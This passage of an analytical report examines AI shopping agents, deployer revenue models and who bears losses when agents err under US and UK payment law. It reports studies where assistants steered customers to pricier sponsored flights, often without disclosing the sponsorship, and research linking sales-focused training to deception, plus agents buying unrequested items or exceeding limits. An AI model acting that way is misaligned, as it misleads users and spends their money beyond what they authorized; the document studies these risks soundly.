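In the experiments described so far, the pressure on agents came from sellers and web pages. A deployer can also steer its own agent toward sellers that pay the deployer. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) calls this the "agentic loyalty problem".

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants for a flight-booking company. The instructions encouraged but didn't require the assistant to favor airlines that paid the company a commission. When the user asked for a flight, the assistant could recommend a sponsored one or a much cheaper one. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer.

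Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models also favored the expensive flight more often for customers who seemed well off (64%) than for poorer ones (49%).

The user can lose far more than the deployer gains. In a replication of the experiment, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other flight cost $500 to $700. At the midpoints of these ranges, a customer who bought the sponsored flight would overpay by $750, while a 10% commission on it would bring the deployer $135.

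Varying the commission from 1% to 20% had no consistent effect. The models responded more reliably to the effect on the customer's finances. A deployer therefore can't count on steering an agent just by telling it that one seller pays more, but a mild request to favor that seller often works.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on settings. When models mentioned a sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so a customer who later checked the facts would find no errors.

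Deployers can also instruct their agents to act only for the customer. Many models recommended fewer sponsored flights when given this instruction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A deployer that adds such an instruction needs to check whether it has any effect.

The instructions in these experiments encouraged agents to favor deployers, so the results don't show that agents do so by nature. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant without such instructions has no reason to prefer one merchant's revenue. Merchants may therefore see its advice as weak salesmanship. The paper suggests leaving the job of selling well for them to a separate agent with an openly commercial role.

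The replication, *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, their rate fell to 1.0%, and the OpenAI models' rate fell from 53% to zero.

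This remedy takes little effort, but the user has to think of it and then read the table. Someone who delegates her shopping may not want to do either. A deployer could build the comparison into every order, but a deployer that earns commissions from sponsored flights would lose money by doing so.

The replication also shows how fragile such measurements are. In the first attempt, a technical limit on the grading model made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65% for a comparable model. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with roughly 71% implied by the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model between the two studies. The replication supported the broad finding, but each exact percentage applies only to the model version and setup tested.

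In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the one study with human participants, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. People chose sponsored books substantially more often when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade them than when a search engine only placed those books prominently.

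It is less clear that the persuasion hurt them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that the experiment found no significant fall in how participants valued their book when they could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. A deployer that promotes whatever pays the highest commission may promote worse or more expensive products.

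### How tuning on sales could raise errors

The booking company in Wu and colleagues' experiment asked for steering. A deployer could also get more profitable errors by accident if it trains its agent to complete sales. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a developer scores the model's actions and adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely.

Suppose the score counts orders that users don't return. In 100 cases, the agent isn't sure whether the user wants an item, and in 60 of those the user does. A cautious version of the agent always asks and completes 60 orders. A bolder version buys without asking and completes 100. If users return 5% of the 40 unwanted orders, the bolder version still scores 98, so training favors it. The company sees a 63% rise in sales and may never learn that 38 of those orders were mistakes.

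The bolder version would still score higher at a claim rate of 60%, with 76 completed orders. But if the deployer earned $3 per order and had to refund the full $30 price itself, it would lose $420 with the bolder version and earn $180 with the cautious one. A refund duty would give the deployer a reason to change the agent, but training would keep favoring the bolder version until someone included the cost of refunds in the score.

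Experiments support part of this account. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) used simulated audiences to train models on three tasks, including sales, and found that small improvements in performance came with sharp increases in deception. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) tested a sales agent in three-round conversations with a simulated buyer and found a trade-off between honesty and sales. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents and warns about training agents to maximize financial gain.

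All three studies looked at agents that sell or bargain. None trained a shopping agent on completed orders and counted the unwanted ones. The claim that such an agent would learn to ask less often or favor expensive items is an inference, although Shimizu and colleagues showed that agents buy more readily when their instructions stress finishing the purchase.

In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning produced no clear change in the agents' behavior, which is some evidence against a strong effect. Companies may train for much longer, so this doesn't rule out the problem. In the same study, training aimed at honesty made agents lie less often. This suggests that a deployer can reduce deception if it chooses to measure it.

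### What reduces errors, and at what cost

A clear spending limit worked best in Shimizu and colleagues' tests. When an otherwise attractive item cost 20% more than the user's stated limit, the models bought it 0.4% of the time. Even models that had bought every such item below the limit bought none at that price.

Below the limit, however, the price hardly mattered. Unless the instructions called for caution, the agents bought 91% to 99% of the time, whether the item cost 12% or 90% of the limit. They saw only one product at a time, so the test doesn't show whether they would have chosen a cheaper alternative. But a $10 limit that stops an agent from buying a $13 carton of eggs doesn't make it prefer a $6 carton to a $9.50 one.

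More detailed rules reduced errors, but the agents also made fewer permitted purchases on their own. Shimizu and colleagues gave each agent a short list of one person's rules, such as asking before buying anything nonreturnable. Across the 16 models, the average rate of buying when the person would have wanted a say fell from 62% to 27%. But the share of cases in which the agents asked for confirmation rose from 4% to 32%, and the share of permitted purchases that they failed to make on their own rose from 15% to 36%.

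The researchers had derived the rules from each person's answers to the same cases, so the agents would probably do worse in unfamiliar situations. People who write their own rules may also leave most decisions for later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants told the agent to ask them in most situations, then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests.

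A separate check before each purchase interrupted users less often than asking about every purchase would. Shimizu and colleagues had a second, cheaper model read the shopper's main concern and the product information. If the information didn't settle the concern, the agent had to ask the user. For all 16 models, the check stopped every purchase based on weak evidence. With the most permissive instructions, it led to 181 confirmation requests, compared with 657 if the agents had asked every time, and it interrupted only 2% of purchases with good evidence.

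This is the closest tested equivalent to the $10,000 check in the grocery example, but its perfect score overstates how well it would work in practice. The researchers had removed or muddled the evidence in the test cases, which is exactly the fault the check looks for. They also applied it to recorded decisions, not in a working shop. Real product pages would contain less obvious problems, and the check doesn't cover other reasons to ask the user, such as a final sale.

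Ordinary software can catch some errors without AI by comparing a new charge with past receipts and listed prices. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, repeat charges and prices above the list price made up 112 of the 141 times that a seller's trap worked. Chen and colleagues recommend these checks but didn't test how many errors the checks would prevent.

Using a stronger model is simpler but can be expensive. On a separate set of research questions in the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 used about $2.20 of computing per question, while GPT-6 Luna used 1.5 cents. Buying groceries should take much less work, but if the difference were a tenth as large, the stronger model would still cost about 22 cents more per order, or $220,000 more a month for a million monthly orders.

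In the grocery example, 20,000 of those orders are errors. Suppose the stronger model prevented half of them. If the deployer keeps $1.50 on each error, switching would cost it the $220,000 plus $15,000 in lost income from errors, so it would stay with the weaker model. If it paid $30 per error in refunds and penalties, preventing 10,000 errors would save it $270,000 after lost commissions, which is more than the $220,000, so it would switch.

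## AI buying agents in use: how deployers earn and who bears the loss

Whether a deployer would pay for a more accurate model depends on how much it earns from each order and how much of the loss from an error it bears. Companies' announcements and terms give some information about what they earn per order. The deployer's share of the loss depends on state law, federal regulations and card companies' private rules.

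### What the deployer earns from an order

OpenAI has tried two arrangements. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the chat. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), merchants paid "a small fee on completed purchases" and users paid nothing extra. Merchants remained the sellers, took payment through their own systems and handled returns.

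This commission resembles the arrangement in the model where the deployer has to return only its own share. If the fee were 3%, OpenAI would earn 90 cents on a $30 grocery order. The merchant pays for refunds, so an error could cost OpenAI at most those 90 cents and whatever it loses when annoyed users leave.

OpenAI said that the fee didn't influence product results and that it didn't prefer items with Instant Checkout. But when several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI said it did this to improve the user's experience, and many shoppers probably do like paying in the chat. The ranking also gave merchants who paid the fee an advantage over those who didn't.

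OpenAI soon moved away from Instant Checkout and by March 2026 had redesigned how users find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI returned to payments on November 13, 2026, with ChatGPT Wallet. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she sees the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. The shop sets the price and handles delivery and returns, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

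For now, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro can use the wallet, so OpenAI earns a subscription fee from every user. If that is all it earns, it gains no more from an unwanted order than it did from Fowler's eggs. A merchant fee like the one for Instant Checkout would let OpenAI earn money from unwanted orders, and users might not notice because merchants would pay it.

Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on payments products, told CNBC that when people find something they are excited to buy, "we want to be able to get them through to that endpoint". That is a reasonable aim for a shop assistant, but a team judged only on completed purchases would also count unwanted ones as successes.

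Amazon's Buy For Me lets a user buy from another merchant without leaving Amazon's store, by having an agent pass her payment and shipping details to that merchant. Amazon also sells its own goods and charges sellers in its marketplace a share of each sale. It can therefore earn different amounts on the same pair of shoes depending on where its agent buys them, which creates a conflict of interest even if Amazon earns nothing from Buy For Me.

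Perplexity introduced its shopping features for paying users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so it too has subscription income from them. Google makes most of its money from advertising. A deployer funded by ads is paid when it shows or recommends a product, before anyone has bought it, so a refund doesn't reduce its income. Meta, another advertising company, has a shopping agent called Muse that can go through a checkout but leaves the final approval to the user.

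Payment companies earn from agents' orders too. Stripe, which built Instant Checkout with OpenAI, can complete an agent's purchase with a one-time virtual card. Merchants say these count as commercial cards and cost them more to accept, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

Today's fees may not predict later ones. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, quotes Phil Bruno of the payments company ACI Worldwide, who calls the competition a "land grab" for standards that could keep commerce in the winners' systems for decades. Companies competing this way often charge little at first. A deployer that takes no commission today could add one once users and shops depend on its agent, which would weaken its incentive to prevent errors even if the software stayed the same.

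### Agents that charge for their own failures

A deployer that bills by usage can earn from an order that never goes through. OpenAI sells prepaid credits for some of its services. Its *Service Credit Terms* make these sales final, with refunds only where the law requires them. Credits expire after a year, and customers are "solely responsible for verifying" that OpenAI has deducted the right amount from their balance.

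OpenAI's *How do I request a refund for my ChatGPT subscription?* says that subscription payments are generally non-refundable, but that the company may refund a verified billing error or a validated unauthorized charge. Under a similar rule, an agent's failed attempt to buy shoes would probably count as neither, because the user asked the agent to try and the agent used the computing.

Suppose a deployer charges users 50 cents for each attempt its agent makes at an order, of which 30 cents covers the deployer's costs, and the agent repeats failed attempts until one succeeds. If 80% of attempts succeed, the average order takes 1.25 attempts, so the user pays 62.5 cents and the deployer earns 25 cents. If the deployer raises the success rate to 95%, the user pays about 53 cents and the deployer earns about 21 cents. On a million orders a month, the improvement would reduce the deployer's monthly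 profit by about $40,000, before engineering costs. It would still be worthwhile if it attracted enough new users, which is the usual reason companies improve products they sell by the unit.

In July 2025 the company behind the AI coding tool Cursor apologized and offered refunds after a pricing change left some users with unexpected charges. The dispute was about unclear prices, not about paying for an agent's mistakes, but it shows that even programmers find it hard to predict their usage.

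Usage is also hard to check. Most AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A model can produce the same sentence from different sequences of tokens, and the user sees the sentence but not the tokens. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), Ander Artola Velasco and colleagues showed that this gives a provider a reason to report more tokens than the model used, and that the user can't prove the overcharge. Finding the most profitable false report that wouldn't arouse suspicion is computationally hard, but they wrote a simple algorithm that overcharged significantly and cost less to run than it earned. They tested it on several open-weight models. They showed what a dishonest provider could do, but didn't accuse any company of doing it.

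The proposed remedy is to charge by the character instead of by the token, so that splitting a sentence into more tokens earns nothing extra. This would remove the incentive to miscount tokens, but not the incentive to let an agent search six shops when two would do, because a longer search produces more characters as well as more tokens.

Charging by result is better at discouraging wasted effort. If the deployer in the example charged 55 cents per completed order, however many attempts it took, it would earn 17.5 cents per order at an 80% success rate and about 23 cents at 95%, so it would gain from raising the success rate.

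If deployers charge for results, somebody has to define a result. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, has charged 99 cents for each question the agent resolves, and it has counted a question as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. That count includes customers who gave up as well as those who got their answer. Paying a shopping agent's deployer for each order the user doesn't return would create the same problem, because the deployer would still earn the full fee on every error the user missed.

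### Incidents so far

In 2025, the AI agent Operator bought eggs that its user hadn't asked it to buy. This is still one of the few well-documented cases of a consumer's agent spending real money on an unrequested purchase. Many of the other stories are hypothetical. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* opens with an imagined parcel that the reader never ordered. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), written by Aashis Luitel, gives a hypothetical example of an agent that buys a shirt after being told only to find one.

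A short list of incidents is weak evidence of how often agents make mistakes, because few agents have bought things without supervision. In December 2025, Visa reported only hundreds of real purchases by agents, all in controlled pilots, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). If 2% of a thousand purchases were mistakes, there would be 20 to report, and most of those users would probably just return the item.

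Users have also been reluctant. Sataua cites a survey of fashion shoppers in the US and UK in which 7% said they would let an assistant buy under preset conditions without their approval. ACI Worldwide, which commissioned the survey, sells payment software to merchants.

ChatGPT Wallet would probably have stopped the egg order. Operator was also supposed to ask before buying, but that safeguard depended on the agent stopping at the right moment. With the wallet, the card network supplies the substitute card number only after the user's scan, so an agent that fails to ask cannot pay. The scan protects users less if they approve without reading. If a user misses an extra carton in the basket, she buys it by accident, and OpenAI has a record that she authorized the purchase.

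This checkpoint may change. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). It plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases but has given no date. Mastercard went further in September 2026, when it introduced a virtual card that an agent can use without asking the cardholder before each purchase. Cardholders can cap spending, restrict which shops the agent uses, or choose to approve orders first.

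### One purchase over budget

Suppose a user tells her agent to buy running shoes for no more than $100. It orders a $160 pair from an independent shop without asking her. If the deployer takes 3% of the sale, it earns $4.80 instead of the $3 it would have earned on a $100 pair.

Her easiest remedy is to return the shoes under the shop's normal policy. If the shop doesn't take returns, she has to rely on the rules below, nearly all of which were written for people.

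#### The deployer's terms

Deployers commonly disclaim responsibility for transactions between their users and other merchants. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may find a disclaimer unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, if it places all responsibility on the user.

In *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, Goodwin, a law firm that advises financial technology companies, considers the dispute between user and deployer the real legal risk. No statute settles that dispute, so the outcome would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The shoes are an easy case because the limit was explicit. In Goodwin's harder example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the deployer could reply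 that she never mentioned it.

Either way, she would have to bring a claim against a large company over $160. Few people would, so even a favorable legal rule might produce a very low claim rate.

#### The electronic transactions act

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act probably binds the user to the agent's order, but it makes an exception for errors that a person had no chance to correct. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, companies can't override that exception in their terms.

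The exception is narrow, however. Section 10 of the act covers an error that an individual makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". It fits a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on an automated order form. The user in the example typed $100 correctly, and her own agent then made the mistake while dealing with the shop. She could argue that the agent is the deployer's, and so belongs to another person, but she still didn't make the error. Outside the exception, the act leaves the error to other law, including the ordinary law of mistake.

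To use the exception, she would also have to notify the other side promptly, take reasonable steps to return the shoes and not have benefited from them. A user whose agent bought the wrong eggs, for example, would lose this right after eating them.

Even so, the act may already influence how companies design agents. A confirmation screen gives the user a chance to correct an error, which makes the order harder to undo. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks such considerations help explain why many agents still don't operate entirely on their own. Another likely reason is that shoppers are reluctant to let an agent complete a purchase without their approval.

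#### Paying by debit card

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a bank account. It limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized transfers to $50 if she reports the problem within two business days, and to $500 in most later cases. She can lose more if she waits more than 60 days after the bank statement to report it.

These limits don't help someone whose transfer counts as authorized. The official commentary on the regulation describes a consumer who gives another person, such as a relative or co-worker, her card and the authority to make transfers. If that person exceeds the authority, the consumer is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. On this reading, the user owes the whole $160, and calling her bank would protect her only from the agent's later purchases.

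The commentary doesn't mention software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, had issued no rule or guidance on AI agents when Chargeflow checked in November 2026. Lawyers and bankers have asked whether an agent is a "person" under the regulation. The question may matter less than it seems, because the regulation defines a person to include organizations, and an organization runs the agent.

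The law firm Goodwin calls the position between user and bank "largely settled", while another firm, FBT Gibbons, in *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, calls it a gap in consumer protection. Both expect much the same outcome, but Goodwin is describing how a bank would probably treat the claim, and FBT Gibbons is objecting that nobody chose this result for agents. The regulation was written on the assumption that a consumer had either authorized a payment or hadn't.

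Banks are addressing customers' use of AI tools in their contracts. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), which took effect on November 24, the bank may treat requests sent through a customer's AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. It may also block particular tools.

#### Paying by credit card

A credit card gives her better chances. Regulation Z caps her liability for unauthorized use at $50, but use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The agent had actual authority to spend only up to $100, but it may have had apparent authority to spend more, because the shop saw a valid card and no sign of a limit. Goodwin thinks the standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its authority.

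That could change if the payment itself carried the spending limit. FBT Gibbons explains that Stripe and OpenAI's checkout protocol uses a payment token that works only for one merchant and one basket total. A token restricted to $100 would fail at a $160 checkout. If a shop could see the limit and took the larger payment anyway, it could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent had authority to spend that much.

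Regulation Z also lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The shop sent what the agent ordered, so she would have difficulty arguing that it didn't deliver as agreed. She has a better chance if she refuses the shoes, although state law determines what counts as accepting them. If she wins the dispute, the card issuer credits her account and the shop bears the loss in practice, according to Goodwin.

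The law firm worries that dissatisfied shoppers will misuse this right. A shopper who merely dislikes the color of her shoes has a reason to say she never accepted them, and a shop with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose its payment processor.

#### Visa's rule

Visa introduced a framework for payments by agents on April 18, 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, 2026). According to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, section 4.1.23.10 of the October 24 edition makes the cardholder responsible for any actions taken by the company that provides the agent. An earlier version of Visa's wording, quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, treated the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

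The same rules require the agent to use only criteria that the cardholder has defined. If the agent orders $160 shoes, it breaks its provider's obligation to Visa, but the cardholder is still responsible for what it did. Visa can disqualify the provider, which could give a deployer whose errors are frequent and visible a strong incentive to prevent them. But Visa hears mainly about purchases that somebody disputes.

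Visa's rule is a private rule between participants in a card network, so it can't cancel consumers' existing dispute rights under federal regulations. Chargeflow reports that the rule sets up no new dispute procedure. According to Goodwin, a deployer that follows network rules may avoid network fines, but its users can still claim that the agent broke a contract or exceeded its authority.

Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't address agents when FBT Gibbons examined them. Fortune asked Mastercard who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorized purchase. The company pointed to Verifiable Intent, its system for recording what a cardholder authorized, but didn't say who would pay. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card company that covers agents' mistakes.

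#### What each outcome costs the deployer

The table shows who ends up out of pocket under each outcome, leaving aside fees, legal costs and the resale value of the shoes.

| What happens | User | Shop | Deployer with a 3% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps the shoes and says nothing | Pays $160 | Makes its normal profit | Earns $4.80 |
| Her bank rejects a debit dispute | Pays $160 | Makes its normal profit | Earns $4.80 |
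| The shop accepts a return | Pays nothing | Loses the sale | Earns $4.80, or nothing if it returns the fee |
| A credit card dispute succeeds | Pays nothing | Loses the sale | Earns $4.80, or nothing if it returns the fee |
| She recovers the full price from the deployer | Pays nothing | Makes its normal profit | Loses $155.20 |

The deployer loses money only in the last outcome, which depends on unsettled law and a determined user. In the others, the card rules move the loss between the user and the shop, neither of whom wrote the software. Large merchants can use contracts to make a deployer take on the risk as a condition of doing business, but Goodwin doubts that smaller ones have the leverage.

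Agents can also pay without a card. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, has developed x402, a protocol that lets agents pay in stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to an ordinary currency. These payments settle instantly, and FBT Gibbons explains that the user then has no chargeback and no protection under Regulation E. A deployer that picks the payment method therefore has some control over the claim rate. If it wanted fewer refunds, it could present stablecoins as the cheaper and faster option, and that description may well be accurate.

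### Who should bear the loss?

Banks think they are exposed to decisions they can't inspect. Revell (2026) reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a coalition of global banks thought shopping agents were outpacing consumer protections. JPMorgan Chase has started to block agents that shop with card numbers its customers gave them. Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, so banks evidently disagree about whether the risk is worth the extra business.

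Merchants fear that they will pay by default. Suresh, head of agentic commerce at Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants, argues their side in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. She thinks fraud is reasonably well covered, because the card issuer generally carries the risk when an agent has authenticated properly. But she sees no clear answer on who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction or buys the wrong item. If there is no signed record of the instruction, she expects card issuers to side with their customers, including those who falsely claim that their agent went rogue.

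In November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney made the clearest call for deployers to pay. Speaking at a banking conference covered by PYMNTS, the attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

This proposal fits the shoe case well. The bank saw a valid payment, the shop saw a normal order, and the user had done her part by setting a limit. Only the deployer had both the $100 limit and the $160 price, and comparing them takes one line of code. The deployer is also better placed than the shop to dispute a false claim, because it can look up what the user said. The proposal is harder to apply when the instruction was vague, because the two sides can then disagree about whether the order was within the mandate.

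Consumers have had little organized say in the card networks' rules, and most of the advice they get is to be careful. Kiplinger suggests a separate bank account with a small balance for the agent, instant alerts, and read-only access where possible. These precautions are sensible, but they give the user back some of the work she was trying to delegate. In March 2026, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, instead proposed revising Regulation E so that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors fixed.

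FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that this wasn't the time for laws on AI agents and that audit trails show what really happened, according to Chargeflow. He was speaking at the Reuters event where he compared agents to tools. He has a point about timing, because a law written in 2025 might have been built around Instant Checkout, which OpenAI dropped within months. But while regulators wait, Visa, Wells Fargo and the deployers are writing their own rules, which users can accept or decline but not negotiate.

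The British government has been more willing to reconsider its payment rules. Under UK law, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank, and payment companies usually bear the loss from unauthorized payments. In July 2026, the Treasury consulted on whether the rules on consent, identity checks and who bears losses need to change for agents. The consultation closed on October 6, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November. The European Commission has gone further and drafted a law, the Digital Fairness Act.

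### How far the app store comparison holds

The companies in the app store cases and the deployers of buying agents both decide what approval a purchase needs, and many of them take a share of the sale. Amazon let a child spend $19.99 without a password, and a deployer similarly decides whether its agent may spend $160 without a face scan. Removing these checks makes buying easier and lets more mistaken purchases through, and both increase the company's income.

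Amazon, however, kept 30% of each in-app purchase, which would be $48 on a $160 sale, while a 3% fee brings in $4.80. A shop that takes back worn shoes also bears a real loss, unlike a game developer that refunds virtual acorns, so it has a reason to complain to the deployer. The deployer's incentive to tolerate errors should therefore be weaker when its agent buys other companies' physical goods at a low commission. The incentive would be about as strong as in the app stores if the agent bought digital items or the deployer sold its own goods.

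The most obvious difference is who makes the mistake. In the Amazon case, a child pressed the button, and Amazon could at least argue that her parents had let her. When an agent misreads a price limit, the deployer's own product has failed with no third person involved, so the deployer looks more responsible than Amazon was.

It also makes the error harder to prevent. Amazon could have solved most of its problem by asking parents one clear question, but no single screen can make an agent understand every instruction, and a court might accept that some mistakes are unavoidable. But a deployer would struggle to use that defense if it had chosen a cheaper model over a better one. Chen and colleagues' benchmark showed that changing the model alone can prevent some payment errors.

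The comparison is weakest on authority. Unlike the parents, the user of a buying agent knows that it spends money, because she uses it to buy things. Her position is closer to that of the company in *Towers World Airways*, which had to pay for its pilot's unapproved fuel purchases.

But that case was about who had to pay the card issuer. It doesn't follow that the company had to forgive the pilot. Similarly, a rule that makes the user pay her bank doesn't settle whether the deployer should pay her back. Visa's rule and the commentary on Regulation E don't cover repayment by the deployer, so they can't show that the user should bear the final loss.

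Whether an agent's error is unfair under the test from the Amazon case depends on the kind of error. The user whose agent bought the $160 shoes lost money, and such losses could be substantial across many users. She had already set a limit, and although the deployer might say she could have avoided the loss by asking to approve every order, doing so would defeat the purpose of the agent. Ignoring the limit also has no obvious benefit to anyone. Her case looks at least as strong as the parents'.

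The case would be weaker if she had asked only for "good running shoes" and received the $160 pair, because she could reasonably have avoided the problem by naming a price. If the agent had instead stayed under her limit but chosen the $95 pair, which paid a commission, over an equally good $70 pair, she would have approved the charge without knowing why the agent picked that pair. The app store cases offer little guidance here because they concerned charges that nobody had approved. The experiments on sponsored flights are more relevant.

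The last big difference is that a deployer's records would let it count its agent's errors. Nobody could count the unauthorized purchases in the Amazon case, but a deployer that compared orders with instructions every night could count exactly how many orders exceeded a stated limit. It would then be difficult for the deployer to plead ignorance, and the court held Amazon liable partly because of what the company knew.

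Outsiders can't see what the user told the agent. In Luitel's example, the shop's records show an order from the user's account, the payment company's show a charge, and only the AI provider's show that she said not to buy. All three sets of records may be accurate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that Google's Agent Payments Protocol is designed to connect them with signed records of what the user asked for and what the agent bought. Luitel wants the user to see and approve the structured version of her request before the agent starts, because an error in translating the request would otherwise become part of the official record.

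Companies have their own reasons to keep such records. Goodwin recommends them to deployers and merchants as part of a "defensible authorization chain", and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that logs can help a company show that a user had authorized the agent. A company that builds its logs for its own defense may record the approval in detail but little about why the agent chose one product over another. Visa requires an order confirmation to remain available for at least 120 days, but TinyFish points out that the confirmation shows what the agent bought, not how it interpreted the instruction.

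A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. According to Fortune, it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking the deployer's records to those of the shop and the payment company. The parents in the Amazon case had to remember who had bought what up to five years earlier. The user of a buying agent could instead look up her exact words, if the deployer had kept them and would show her.

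## Evidence on refund duties and shifting the loss

Deployers have rarely been required to pay for their agents' mistakes, so there is little direct evidence of how they would respond to such a duty. Banks are the closest comparison, because the law has made them pay for disputed transactions in some places and periods but not in others.

### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

As cash machines spread, some customers found withdrawals on their statements that they didn't remember making. The bank's records showed that somebody had used the card and PIN, but not who. In the United States, the bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove that the customer was responsible. British banks could often refuse, insisting that their systems were secure and that the customer must have been careless or dishonest.

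Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, compared Britain and the United States in papers from 1993 onward. He argued that British banks grew careless because their customers paid for the fraud. American banks spent less on security but suffered less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

One of his British examples involved cash machines that printed the full account number on the receipt. A thief could watch a customer type her PIN, pick up her discarded receipt and make a working copy of her card. Printing only part of the number would have cost almost nothing, but a bank that blamed its customers for fraudulent withdrawals had little to gain from the change.

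The comparison has serious limits. American and British banks also differed in size, technology and the criminals they faced. A British bank that blamed a customer for a withdrawal had no reason to record it as fraud, so the two countries' figures weren't comparable. Anderson also knew many of the British cases from advising customers who were suing their banks, so those cases weren't a random sample. His work shows that banks can neglect a cheap fix when somebody else bears the loss, but not how much fraud a refund duty prevents.

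Online banking raised the same problem. Some early British contracts made customers who accepted a password liable for any transaction the bank said was made with it. Wells Fargo's new terms similarly let the bank treat an AI tool's requests as the customer's own. *Are Payment Card Contracts Unfair?* (Bentham's Gaze, 2016) reports that Anderson and several colleagues asked European regulators to let banks pass fraud losses on to customers only if people could follow the security procedures without undue effort. As an alternative, they suggested the American approach of protecting customers and leaving banks to manage the risk through fraud detection.

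### Britain's duty to refund scam victims

A more recent test began in October 2024, when Britain made payment firms refund victims of authorized push payment scams. In these common scams, a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, for example by posing as her builder. Because she approves the payment herself, the rules on unauthorized payments don't protect her. A user whose agent exceeds her instructions can have the same problem if her bank treats the payment as authorized.

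Under the new duty, the victim claims from her own bank, which normally has to refund her within five business days. The firm that received the money pays half of the refund. Refunds are compulsory up to £85,000 per claim. Her bank may deduct up to £100, and may refuse the claim if she didn't take enough care, but it can do neither if a vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself. The duty doesn't cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or disputes about the quality of goods.

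Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, its members returned 68% of the money their customers lost. Firms outside the code returned 17%, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee. Average losses on transactions under the code were just over a quarter as large, but the members were mostly large banks and may simply have had better fraud controls.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the duty, hired Frontier Economics to evaluate the duty's first year. The firm's *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) estimates that scam losses were 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The table shows some other changes.

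| Measure | Before the duty | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Yearly losses on transfers abroad, which the duty excludes | £21 million | £60 million |

The PSR (2026) gives a higher refund rate of 88%, or £316 million in the first 18 months. This rate excludes claims outside the duty, about 31% of the total. Neither rate includes victims who never report the scam to their bank, and in a survey only half of victims had sought a refund.

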